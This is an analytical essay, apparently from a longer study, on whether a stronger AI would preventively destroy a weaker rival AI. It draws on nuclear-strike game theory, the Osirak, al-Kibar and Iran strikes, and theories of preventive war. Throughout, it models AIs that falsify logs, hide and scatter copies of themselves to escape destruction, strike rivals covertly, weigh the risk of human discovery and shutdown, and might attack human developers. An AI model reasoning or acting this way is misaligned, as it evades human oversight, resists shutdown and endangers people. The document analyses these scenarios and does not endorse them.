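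The evidence on nuclear programmes fits the prediction that states watching a rival's programme will wait before attacking. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 peacetime cases. Preventive attacks were rare throughout, with a likelihood of about 6% where estimates put the bomb less than four years away and 1.9% where they put it further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group. It isn't always clear from such figures whether the estimate or the interest in attacking came first, since a government that is thinking of attacking may also take a more alarming view of the target.

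In this model, better monitoring can make preventive war less likely and a bomb more likely, according to Chicago Policy Review. A watcher that often learns that a programme is still in its first stage has less reason to attack on suspicion, so the builder gets more time and may finish before the next signal. This may still be a good trade for the stronger AI, because it can accept a slightly higher risk that its rival finishes in exchange for fewer unnecessary strikes. It would be a poor trade if the two stages could follow each other within hours.

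Waiting also affects bargaining. In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects to get one will turn down an early deal. Therefore, if the stronger AI is known for waiting until the last moment, the weaker AI may keep growing to get better terms.

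### How poor intelligence leads to more attacks

In Bas and Coe's model, the builder always keeps building if there is no deal, because the watcher offers no reward for stopping. A weaker side that expects its rival to catch it might instead decide not to build. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) includes this choice in its model.

The weaker state decides secretly whether to build a bomb. If it hasn't built one, it can prove this by opening its facilities to inspection. Some states would lose little by doing so, but others would rather be attacked, and the stronger state doesn't know which kind it faces. If the facilities stay closed, the stronger state relies on an intelligence system that reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with a fixed probability. It wants to attack only if there is a bomb to destroy.

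Jelnov and colleagues find that poor intelligence can make a state more willing to attack. If the weaker state wants a bomb badly enough, poor intelligence encourages it to build one, since it may well escape notice. The stronger state knows this, so it attacks after every report of "bomb" and sometimes even after a report of "no bomb". If the intelligence is very good, the weaker state rarely builds. The stronger state then never attacks after a report of "no bomb", and it may hold back even after a report of "bomb", because a false alarm is a serious possibility when the weaker state so rarely builds.

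The dividing line depends on what the weaker state wants. Set the value it places on having a bomb and being left alone at 1, and on having a bomb and suffering an attack at 0. If it values peace without a bomb at *w* and an attack without a bomb at *r*, the stronger state is aggressive when the accuracy of its intelligence is below

(1 − *r*)/(1 − *r* + *w*).

In the paper's worked example, *w* is 0.15, *r* is 0.1, and inspection is unacceptable to 90% of weaker states. The paper's formula gives a dividing line of about 86%, although the paper prints 82%. The first row of the table shows this example, and the second applies the same formulas to more accurate intelligence.

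| Accuracy of intelligence | Chance that the weaker state builds | Chance of attack if it has not built but refuses inspection | Overall chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 50% | 73% |
| 95% | 6% | 4.5% | 9% |

When its intelligence is 80% accurate, the stronger state attacks 37.5% of the time in cases where the weaker state has no bomb, refuses inspection and is correctly reported to have none. It attacks partly because it can't trust the report, and partly because weaker states would be too tempted to build a bomb if a clean report always spared them.

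The weaker state also does better when its rival has better intelligence about it. Jelnov and colleagues point out that it might even help its rival learn more by leaking information about itself. A weaker AI could similarly let its rival monitor its electricity use, for example, without opening everything to inspection. Full inspection would be especially risky, because the access needed to prove its weakness might also show the stronger AI where to strike and what to steal.

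Their model assumes that the weaker side cannot influence what the intelligence system reports, and that both sides know how accurate the system is. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A system that controls its own computers can falsify its logs, and the stronger AI might not know how often false logs had fooled it. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) also considers a weaker state that wants to provoke an attack to gain support at home and abroad. A weaker AI would be unlikely to try this if it expected the attack to destroy it.

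### War on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power result from military investments, which a state decides to make. The prospect of an attack can therefore influence that decision. Many other accounts of preventive war treat a power shift as something that happens to the two sides, like population growth.

In this argument, the weaker side first chooses whether to build up its strength. The stronger side then looks for evidence of a build-up and decides whether to attack before the new strength arrives. If it can see the investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the weaker side knows that a build-up would bring an attack and so does not begin. If the weaker side can invest unnoticed, it may be tempted to finish building before its rival can respond. Its rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence, and the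 target may have built nothing.

Invented numbers show how easily this can happen. As before, the stronger AI loses 10 if it strikes and 100 if it is overtaken. The weaker AI loses 5 by building up, gains 50 if it overtakes its rival, and loses 100 if it is destroyed. If the stronger AI strikes only when it has evidence of a build-up, the weaker AI can expect to gain from building up when the chance of detection is below 30%. Above 30%, it does not build up, and the stronger AI has no reason to strike.

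Now suppose the chance of detection is only 25%. If the stronger AI always spared its rival after finding no evidence, the rival would build. The rival would not bother to build if the stronger AI always struck, so the strikes would be pointless. In equilibrium, the weaker AI builds about 13% of the time, and the stronger AI strikes 60% of the time when it has found nothing. That 60% rises to 86% if the chance of detection falls to 10%.

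Nine out of ten of these strikes without evidence hit an AI that was not building anything. Being overtaken is so much worse for the attacker than carrying out a strike that a suspicion of just 10% is enough to justify one. If the loss from a strike were only 1, a suspicion of 1% would be enough, and 99 out of 100 strikes without evidence would be mistakes. An effective weapon that can be used with little loss therefore makes mistaken attacks more common, even though its owner is acting rationally.

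Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In Jelnov and colleagues' summary, two problems together led to the war. Iraq could not commit to staying without nuclear weapons, and the United States could not establish definitively that Iraq was not trying to get them. Iraq turned out not to have the weapons that the United States feared. On this account, the United States did not need to be sure that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons before attacking, because it could not rule out that possibility.

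Saddam Hussein might have removed the doubt by cooperating fully with the United Nations inspectors, and Jelnov and colleagues suggest why he did not. He thought that admitting weakness would damage him at home and in the Arab world, and might encourage Iran and Israel to attack. He also believed that coalition ground forces would never reach the heart of Iraq and that his regime would survive. So he let the inspectors in but did not cooperate fully, which left the impression that he might have something to hide.

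A weaker AI could face the same dilemma if it had several enemies. Evidence of weakness that reassured the stronger AI might lead a third AI to attack. But Iraq is one case, and the United States may have had other motives for invading. Jelnov and colleagues acknowledge that factors outside their model may have played a role. The war shows that a powerful state can attack a rival over weapons the rival doesn't have, but it doesn't show how often suspicion alone would be enough.

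Debs and Monteiro's result, where it predicts peace, also depends on the weaker side being able to stop its build-up. A state can forgo a bomb and still pursue its other goals, but an AI that stopped improving would set back its ordinary goals too. The stronger AI would also find it harder to say what counted as a build-up.

### What weaker AIs would learn from a policy of striking on discovery

In Debs and Monteiro's transparent case, the threat of attack keeps the peace because the weaker side is safe if it does not build. A policy of striking on discovery removes that safety. A weaker AI faces destruction once the stronger AI finds it, whether it stays small or grows as fast as it can, so the policy gives it no reason to stay small, only reasons to avoid discovery or prepare for the attack.

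A weaker AI can prepare for an attack by growing faster. Suppose it needs ten periods to become safe, and the stronger AI has a 5% chance of finding and destroying it in each. Its chance of survival is about 60%. If it could halve the time by taking a 10% risk of ruining itself, that chance would rise to about 70%. Salib expects a careful AI to check every new version of itself for changes in its goals, but an AI under this threat might decide that it didn't have time.

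This makes the stronger AI's position worse too. In the first example of this section, doubling the chance of a jump from 5% to 10% per period would raise the break-even detection rate from 89% to 94%. Undiscovered rivals would be more dangerous still, because the stronger AI can't strike them. The chance that each one jumps before it fails would rise from 50% to 67%, and the expected loss from each would rise from 50 to 67, an increase larger than the cost of a strike. If there are many hidden rivals, a strike may do more harm by frightening them than good by destroying its target.

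Weaker AIs would also have reason to spread copies of themselves across many machines, so that a survivor could rebuild after an attack. They would also hide, as many probably would anyway. Even an AI that might otherwise have let its rival monitor it would now gain nothing by allowing it. As the stronger AI's information got worse, it would have to act on weaker suspicions and, judging by the models of Jelnov and colleagues and of Debs and Monteiro, would probably make more mistaken attacks. A weaker AI that could already hurt an attacker might prefer to show that it can, but the one in the opening case doesn't have that ability.

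The most dangerous response is to strike first. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) analyses a game between humanity and a misaligned AI that is strong enough to threaten it. Each player chooses whether to attack or ignore the other, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to either player, in illustrative units.

| | The other attacks | The other ignores |
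|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1,000 or 2,000 more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get if neither attacked. The result depends on the game being played only once and on a first strike giving a decisive advantage.

On the day of discovery, the weaker AI has no useful attack to make, so the game does not describe the opening case. It could describe the relationship later, or the stronger AI's relationship with another rival that had acquired one dangerous capability but remained weaker overall. Whether these AIs would attack depends on how much they have to gain from peace. Suppose attacking a peaceful rival were worth only 2,500 instead of 5,000, because the two traded with each other. Each AI would then do best to ignore a rival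 that ignored it and attack one that attacked. An AI in this position should attack if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will.

A known policy of striking on discovery raises that chance to nearly 100%. Only the first column of the table then applies to the weaker AI, and in that column any attack is better than none. Even a 2% chance of crippling the stronger AI would be worth taking if the alternative were certain destruction. A policy meant to prevent a distant threat could therefore give the weaker AI a reason to attack immediately, turning a preventive conflict into a preemptive one.

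A policy of striking on discovery makes weaker AIs hurry and hide only if they learn about it. If the stronger AI could destroy rivals without leaving any trace, its attacks would teach the others nothing. But an intelligent rival might still work out the policy by following the same reasoning as the stronger AI. If all weaker AIs have already done so, they are hurrying and hiding anyway, and striking the next one found makes matters no worse. The policy does the most damage when some weaker AIs still expect to be left alone.

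The stronger AI could keep some of the benefits of the threat by announcing that it would strike only AIs that passed a certain size or refused monitoring. Weaker AIs would then have a reason to stay small and visible, and the stronger AI would notice more of their jumps in capability in time to respond. But the weaker AIs would have to believe that it would spare them if they complied, which is difficult when a small, well-monitored AI is so easy to destroy. The stronger AI has good reason to keep its word only if other AIs can see how it treats the ones that comply.

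## Would the strike work, and what would it cost the attacker?

Attacks on a rival's programme often succeed only partly, though the calculations so far have treated a strike as either a success or a failure. The attacker destroys part of the programme and gains some months or years while the target rebuilds. Complete success is even harder against an AI that can copy itself, and people may notice the attempt.

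### What the stronger AI would have to destroy

The weaker AI consists of running copies, the chips they run on, and stored weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they encode most of what the system can do. Producing such a system also requires knowledge of how to train it, which may be in code, research notes or people's heads.

| What a strike destroys | What the weaker AI loses | The way back |
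|---|---|---|
| All running copies | Work in progress and recent memories | Restart from stored weights |
| Its chips | The means to run and to improve | Find other chips |
| Every copy of the weights | The trained system itself | Somebody trains it again |
| The knowledge of how to build it | Any quick way of starting again | Somebody rediscovers the methods |

An attack that stopped at the first row might set the weaker AI back by a few hours.

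Whether the same AI would come back is less clear. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that an entity with a coherent set of goals may depend on more than a set of weights. It may also need a shared memory, the context it is working from, or a swarm of subagents. Destroying those could end the particular AI that the stronger one discovered, even if its weights survived. That would do little to reassure the stronger AI, because a system restarted from the same weights could be just as good at research.

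The distinction matters more for the victim. If an AI's goals refer to itself in particular, then according to the same paper, its copies would be separate agents whose success it would not value. Such an AI has less reason to spread copies of itself as insurance against an attack, so it would be easier to wipe out.

If the weaker AI does scatter copies of itself, the attacker would have serious trouble eliminating them all. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that the most advanced models are fairly small files and considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous one could run on an unmonitored cluster. Even if only a limited group had received the weights, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them further.

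Even if the stronger AI is likely to destroy any given copy of its rival, it may be unlikely to destroy them all. Suppose there are 20 hidden copies and it has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. Its chance of getting them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To reach the 80% chance of success in the earlier examples, it would need a 98.9% chance for each copy. This assumes that finding one copy reveals nothing about the rest. If the weaker AI hid them all in the same way, finding one might lead to the others, and the attacker's odds would be better.

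The stronger AI might not know for a long time whether its attack had succeeded. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which discusses how people could recover from losing control of an AI, a surviving system would probably stay hidden, and people would be tempted to restore the infrastructure they had disabled, where the AI might have persisted. So an attacker that saw no sign of its rival could not be sure the strike had worked.

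A strike is more likely to work if the rival AI is concentrated in a few places. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI as relatively straightforward technically if it is contained in data centres. If many copies run on consumer hardware, tracking them down could be effectively impossible. Most AIs would probably fall between these extremes, since a copy can run in places where nobody could train its successor. An attack on the large sites could therefore stop training, at least for a time, but leave copies of the weights intact elsewhere.

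That might be enough for the stronger AI's purposes. A copy with few chips is not much of a threat until it finds more. *The Closing Window* similarly notes that some AI systems that can spread by themselves might be far from capable of large-scale harm. Under Ord's equation for software progress, again with *λ* at 0.5, an AI that lost 99% of its chips would progress a tenth as fast from the same starting point.

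The weaker AI in the opening case has only a few hundred chips, all in one small cluster, so it would be easy to disable. But a company could replace that many chips at modest expense, whereas a rival that needed a hundred thousand for its next training run might have to wait a year or more for new ones. The stronger AI would therefore cause the most lasting setback by attacking a large rival, though it could win most quickly against a small one that had not yet copied itself.

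People could also bring the weaker AI back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that switching off the original system may not stop the wider process it belongs to. Here, that process includes the developers. If they still have the training code and want their system back, the stronger AI has to stop them too, which turns a conflict between two AIs into an attack on humans.

### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

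Nobody has seen one AI try to destroy another in this way, so the closest available comparison is air strikes on nuclear programmes. Nuclear programmes also combine expensive machinery, material that the machinery took years to produce, and knowledge. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys cases in which countries bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and calls such attacks relatively rare. These few cases may also make strikes look more effective than they would usually be, because states are more likely to attack when they expect to succeed.

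Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. *Revisiting Osirak*, by the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer, uses new Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed conclusion than the traditional view that the strike substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb. It finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Despite gross inefficiencies, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the Tuwaitha nuclear site.

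The two sides disagree mainly about what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Critics of the raid argue that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a bomb, and that Iraq's fuel supply would probably have stopped if it had tried. If so, Israel closed a slow and conspicuous route to a bomb, and Iraq then pursued a hidden one. Defenders can answer that the delay was long enough, because the hidden route was also slow and Iraq still had no bomb when an American-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha again in 1991. But that outcome owes a good deal to luck, since Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later. The Modern War Institute suggests that the programme might have produced a bomb without that second attack.

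A self-improving AI might be less able to respond as Iraq did. Iraq could increase its effort tenfold because it had been spending little on a bomb, but an AI that already puts everything it has into improvement can only find new resources or take more risks.

**Syria, 2007.** Israel bombed a suspected reactor at al-Kibar. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it, and civil war broke out in 2011. *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), an opinion article critical of such strikes, says the attack caused a delay but did not eliminate Syria's nuclear ambitions. It does not estimate how long the delay was. This is the best of the three cases for the attacker, though the war makes it hard to say how much the strike contributed or what Syria's government would have tried in peacetime.

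**Iran, since 2025.** Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives estimates of the delay from sources familiar with American intelligence. Before June 2025, the agencies thought that Iran could build a weapon in about three to six months. After the first war, they estimated nine months to a year, roughly six months longer. Two months into the second war, the estimate had not changed, partly because American forces had concentrated on conventional targets.

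These figures describe how long the work would take if Iran attempted it. More than a year has passed without an Iranian bomb, but that time doesn't count against the delay unless Iran was doing the work. An AI that never stopped improving would start making up the lost time the day after the strike.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* goes through the programme step by step, which shows why such extensive destruction delayed it only briefly. The last column of the table adds a rough AI counterpart.

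| Part of the programme | Damage | What may survive | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Probably many of the roughly 18,000 in operation | Nearly 4,000 that were not operating, and perhaps some at undeclared sites | Chips |
| Plants that convert uranium to gas and metal | Both main plants at Isfahan | Iran could build new ones | Data centres and their power supply |
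| Highly enriched uranium | Largely intact, though trapped underground | About 440 kg, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment | Stored weights |
| Knowledge | Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 scientists | Probably many other trained scientists | Developers and research results |

The attackers did best against machines and buildings. The uranium took the centrifuges years to enrich, and its survival is a large part of why the estimate is still under a year. Weights are likewise the product of work by the chips that trained them. But uranium can't be copied, and the 440 kg has to be kept somewhere. The UN's nuclear watchdog believes that about half of it was stored in tunnels at Isfahan, and American agencies say they have high confidence that they could detect an attempt to retrieve uranium from that site. Weights can be copied onto a few disks while the originals stay where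 they are.

The comparison with Iran's nuclear program is closer for knowledge. The former nuclear inspector David Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended, so the true setback may be longer than the estimate. Killing an expert removes experience that nobody else has in quite the same form. An AI's know-how is mostly in its weights and notes, so none is lost when one of a hundred identical copies is deleted.

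According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had found no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. That is a better result for the attackers than Iraq's response was for Israel. But the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, because inspectors still had no access to most of the sites.

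Iran's intentions are harder to judge. It is still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its official position is that it does not seek a weapon, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). But on the first day of the second war, US-Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. In October, Sharifi reported in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that his death had weakened the political taboo against them. On 12 November 2026, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, urged the authorities to examine leaving the treaty, an idea that had until then circulated mainly in parliament. A week earlier, the head of Iran's security council had said there was no decision to change the country's nuclear doctrine, according to Naharnet's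 *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

Tehran Times' *After the strikes, Iran rethinks the nuclear threshold* sets out the case for changing Iran's nuclear policy. Iranians who opposed a bomb used to argue that building one would bring a devastating attack. The attack came even though Iran had no bomb, so it is now much harder to argue that restraint keeps the country safe. The newspaper is Iranian and is making Iran's case, and talk of a bomb may be partly a way of bargaining. Still, Debs and Monteiro's model would predict this reasoning, because a threat can persuade the weaker side to hold back only if holding back spares it from attack.

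The attackers also lost information because of the strikes. In February 2026, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026), the IAEA could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, which inspectors should normally verify every month. It relied on satellite pictures, which showed vehicles moving around the tunnels at Isfahan but not what they were doing. By November, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the bombing started. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

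A loss like this could do a stronger AI serious harm. In the first example of the previous section, waiting was the better choice only if the stronger AI detected at least 89% of its rival's jumps in capability in time to respond. Suppose it could detect 95% before a strike but only 70% afterwards, because the survivors had hidden. A strike that failed to eliminate the rival would then mean that waiting was no longer the better choice, as it had been before the strike.

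All three cases fit the conclusion of the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that attacks may halt a programme for a time, but can also drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. The political scientist Scott Silverstone goes further in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019). He says that in the vast majority of historical cases, the attacker created the greater danger it had hoped to avoid, by provoking hostility, rivalry and a desire for revenge.

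That claim is about states, which usually survive a preventive attack, and Osirak supports it better than al-Kibar does. How much it matters for AIs depends on how dangerous the rival already was. In the earlier inequality, the weaker AI had a 30% chance of overtaking the stronger one and, if it did, a 50% chance of destroying it, so the expected loss was 15 out of 100. If an attack made a surviving rival certain to destroy its attacker once it could, that loss would rise to 30. With a one-in-five chance that the rival survives, this adds 3 to the expected loss from striking. In the dark forest, everyone already expects the rival to attack, so a strike can't make it more hostile and the added loss disappears.

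### Strikes that have to be repeated

If a strike only delays the rival, the attacker will have to decide whether to strike again when the delay ends. Iran illustrates the temptation to strike again. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. Israelis call a policy of periodic strikes "mowing the grass", a phrase Gibilisco (2023) used as the title of an article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*.

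Repeated strikes make sense only if each one delays the rival long enough. Suppose the stronger AI loses 10 units of value with each strike and 100 if it is overtaken, and values each month at 95% of the month before. It always strikes at the last possible moment. If each strike buys ten months, the total loss from an endless series of strikes is 10/(1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 25, far less than the loss from being overtaken. If each strike buys three months, the total is about 70. At two months it is about 103, and the stronger AI would do better to let its rival overtake.

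The delays may get shorter, though, because a rival that keeps its software and learns from each attack should recover faster every time. If the first strike delays the rival by ten months and each later strike delays it by half as long as the one before, the total delay is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20 months, however many times the stronger AI strikes.

CSIS's *Why "Mowing the Grass" Won't Work in Iran* raises a related objection. The Israeli scholars who set out the strategy had non-state groups in mind, and wrote that Iran, with its nuclear ambitions, "requires separate treatment". They warned that the strategy might become outdated if those groups acquired more powerful capabilities. It suits an enemy that recovers to about the same strength after each attack, whereas the worry about the weaker AI is that it might come back stronger.

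Even a short delay can be valuable if the stronger AI uses it well. If both AIs double their capability every six months and a strike stops the weaker one for six months, the stronger one's capability doubles relative to its rival's. The stronger AI might also use the time to find the method that made its rival improve so quickly. It gains much less from the delay if it has stalled, or if it considers it too risky to improve itself for the reasons Salib gives.

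Even a strike that erased every trace of the weaker AI would not prevent new rivals, because developers all over the world would keep training new systems, many of them with similar methods. Each new system would tend to start out more capable than the last as the field advanced, so the stronger AI would have less time between discovering a rival and losing the chance to stop it. To prevent new rivals entirely, it would have to stop people from building advanced AI, which would be a far larger undertaking than destroying one small cluster and much harder to hide.

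### Who would notice?

An AI that strikes every rival it finds risks exposure each time. If each strike carries a 5% chance that people discover who was responsible, the chance of at least one discovery in *n* strikes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% after five strikes, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

The risk of discovery may be higher than 5% for later strikes, since investigators who have seen several similar attacks will look for a common cause. If the risk started at 5% and rose by five percentage points with each strike, the chance of discovery within five strikes would be 56%.

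Whether this should deter the stronger AI depends on how dangerous its rivals are. Suppose the AI meets ten rivals, each strike has an 80% chance of success, and people who discover the attacks shut the AI down for good.

| Chance that each rival would destroy the stronger AI if left alone | Stronger AI survives if it never strikes | Survives if it strikes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 44% |
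| 1.5% | 86% | 58% |

Attacking a rival breaks even when the danger it poses is about 6%. An AI that attacked every rival it found, without considering how likely each was to overtake it, would take most of its risks attacking systems that would never have become a threat.

People could more plausibly shut down the stronger AI than its victim, because the stronger AI runs on hundreds of thousands of chips, which need large buildings and a great deal of electricity. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats such an AI as the easy case for a shutdown. It could hide copies of itself elsewhere, but it could not hide the computing power that makes it the stronger of the two. An AI that had already escaped human control, or that people had come to depend on for essential services, would be less likely to be shut down.

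People might also see nothing wrong with the attack, particularly if they feared the weaker AI themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* discusses a proposal for people to build an AI that would hunt down and destroy rogue ones. The idea is hypothetical, and such an AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AIs it hunted. People would have good reason to worry about what it would do next, and more reason if nobody had asked it to hunt. Several AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026, but there is no public evidence that any of them was attacking a rival AI because of the rival's expected growth.

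Other weaker AIs would have the reasons to hurry and hide described in the previous section. An AI of about equal strength would learn that the attacker respects its partners only as long as they can hurt it. It might then refuse to share research, or insist on extra guarantees. If the attacker had 20 such partners, each worth 1 to it, and one strike drove away half of them, it would lose 10, as much as it lost from the strike itself in the example above.

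The stronger AI could avoid much of this by reporting the weaker AI to people and letting them shut it down. People can act openly, and they may be able to reach developers and data centres that the stronger AI cannot touch without revealing itself. The stronger AI would have to explain how it had found the other system, which might be awkward. It would also lose control of the outcome, because people who learned that a small cluster was improving itself unusually fast might keep the weights and run them on more chips.

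## Do states attack rivals that are catching up?

States have often faced a choice similar to the stronger AI's. They had to decide whether to attack a weaker rival that was growing while they still had the advantage, knowing that the attack might fail or make new enemies. Political scientists disagree about whether the stronger or the weaker state usually starts the war, and about how close in power the two must be before war becomes likely.

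### The challenger or the leader?

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics* and tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). A power transition is the period in which a rising power approaches and overtakes a dominant one. Organski argued that the dominant state has little reason to start a war, because the international order already suits it. He thought the likely attacker was a state that grew strong after others had divided the benefits of that order. Such a state becomes dangerous when it nearly matches the leader's power, because it then has both a grievance and a fair chance of winning. Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product, roughly the value of everything a country produces.

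*The War Ledger* does not rule out an attack by the leader. A passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory* says that a state may fight because a rival's gains frighten it, or because it is itself gaining and wants to make its advantage permanent.

Preventive-war theory predicts that the leading state will attack. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), argues that the motive arises when leaders think their state's military power is declining relative to a rival's and fear what will follow. Even a growing state can have this motive if its rival is growing faster. Levy expects the motive to be stronger when the decline is faster, the state expects to end up further behind, a later war seems more likely, and the state has a better chance of winning now with acceptable losses.

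In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland argues that the state most likely to start a major war is the one with the strongest military, once it expects to decline. He measures military, economic and potential power separately. A state can therefore have the best army and still foresee decline, because a rival has more of the resources needed to build future armies. The deeper and more inevitable the decline looks, the more likely war becomes. According to Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the book, besides going to war, the declining state can start a crisis, contain its rival, do nothing or seek an accommodation, and it picks whichever option gives it the best expected chance of survival.

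Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes preventive war as one way for a leading state in decline to restore its position. Levy considers that logic central to Gilpin's theory, but Copeland groups Gilpin with Organski as a theorist who expects the rising state to attack.

Copeland's main objection to power transition theory is that a state has no reason to attack while it is still rising. If it waits, it can get what it wants more easily and with fewer losses. This holds even if it wants status, because a stronger state can win more status. Levy adds a psychological reason to expect patience. In experiments, people offered a nearly certain gain tend not to gamble with it. But a rising state might still attack early if it thought its growth was about to stop or expected the leader to strike first.

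The two theories differ on timing, as an example with invented growth rates shows. Suppose the leader's power grows by 2% a year, and a rival with a fifth of its power grows by 8%. The rival reaches 80% of the leader's power after about 24 years and equality after 28. If "near equality" means at least 80%, power transition theory predicts little danger for the first 24 years. Under preventive-war theory, the leader could attack at any time once it foresees its relative decline. Its odds of winning are best at the start, but it also knows least then about whether the rival will keep growing.

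### A rival that is still far behind

The weaker AI in the opening case has a thousandth of its rival's computing power, so on Organski's account it is much too weak to be a challenger. Preventive-war theorists disagree about this kind of rival.

Levy expects a very large lead to reduce the motive to attack, because a weak but growing opponent does not yet threaten the leader's position and the leader can wait. He makes an exception for critical thresholds. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, it did not fear that Iraq would soon overtake it in overall strength, but an Iraqi nuclear weapon would have been dangerous anyway.

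The speed of a rival's growth also matters. In a later article, *Preventive War* (2011), Levy suggests that leaders who don't know how far a rival will rise may take the speed of its rise as a clue. A fast rise also leaves them less time to find allies, build up their own strength or come to terms with the rival. They are less likely to attack if they expect the shift in power to be temporary. Levy and a co-author argue that this expectation was the critical reason Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s.

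In *Unfair fights*, Schub (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion about large leads. He begins with a bargaining model like Powell's, in which the shift in power needed to cause war doesn't depend on how weak the rising side is at the start. Schub thinks this is unrealistic for two reasons. Fighting a weak state usually does less damage than fighting a strong one, so a smaller shift should be enough to cause war. A cautious leader also dislikes uncertainty, and the outcome is most uncertain when the sides are evenly matched. If *p* is the weaker side's chance of winning, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an even fight but less than 0.05 when *p* is 5%.

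Damage alone can have a large effect. Suppose the share of the value at stake that a war destroys rises in proportion to the rising side's chance of winning, from 3% when that chance is 5% to 30% when it is 50%, and continues to rise at the same rate beyond that. If both sides are very patient, a rising side that starts with a 5% chance has to gain only about 3 percentage points to rule out every deal, while one that starts at 25% has to gain about 28. If it starts at 50%, no gain is large enough, because a later war would destroy so much that threatening one would win the rising side few concessions.

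Levy and Schub disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about waiting. In Levy's account, the leader can watch a rival that is far behind and attack when it gets closer. In Schub's basic model, power shifts once, between the first round and the second, and both sides know it will, so a leader that doesn't attack in the first round misses its best chance. Levy's account therefore applies better to a weaker AI that improves steadily in full view, and Schub's model to one that might leap ahead before its rival can respond.

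### Germany in 1914

Both theories claim the First World War as evidence, but they give Germany opposite roles.

In power transition theory, Germany was the challenger and Britain the leader. But the timing of the war fits the theory poorly. Copeland points out that, on Organski and Kugler's own figures, Germany had clearly surpassed Britain by 1913, before the war began. To address this, Organski and Kugler compared alliances, and found that the war began before the German side had overtaken the British one. Kugler and William Domke later estimated the military power that each state could actually use. By that measure, Germany in 1914 was almost as strong as Britain, France and Russia combined, so it looks more like a dominant military power than a challenger approaching equality.

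In preventive-war theory, Germany was the leader and Russia the rising rival. Russia was reforming its army and modernising its railways, which would let it move troops to the border faster, and it expected to finish by 1917. German military leaders were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone, but they feared that by 1917 they might not be able to beat Russia and France together. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said in 1912, "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better." His Austrian counterpart, Conrad, asked whether it would be better to fight before France and Russia were ready.

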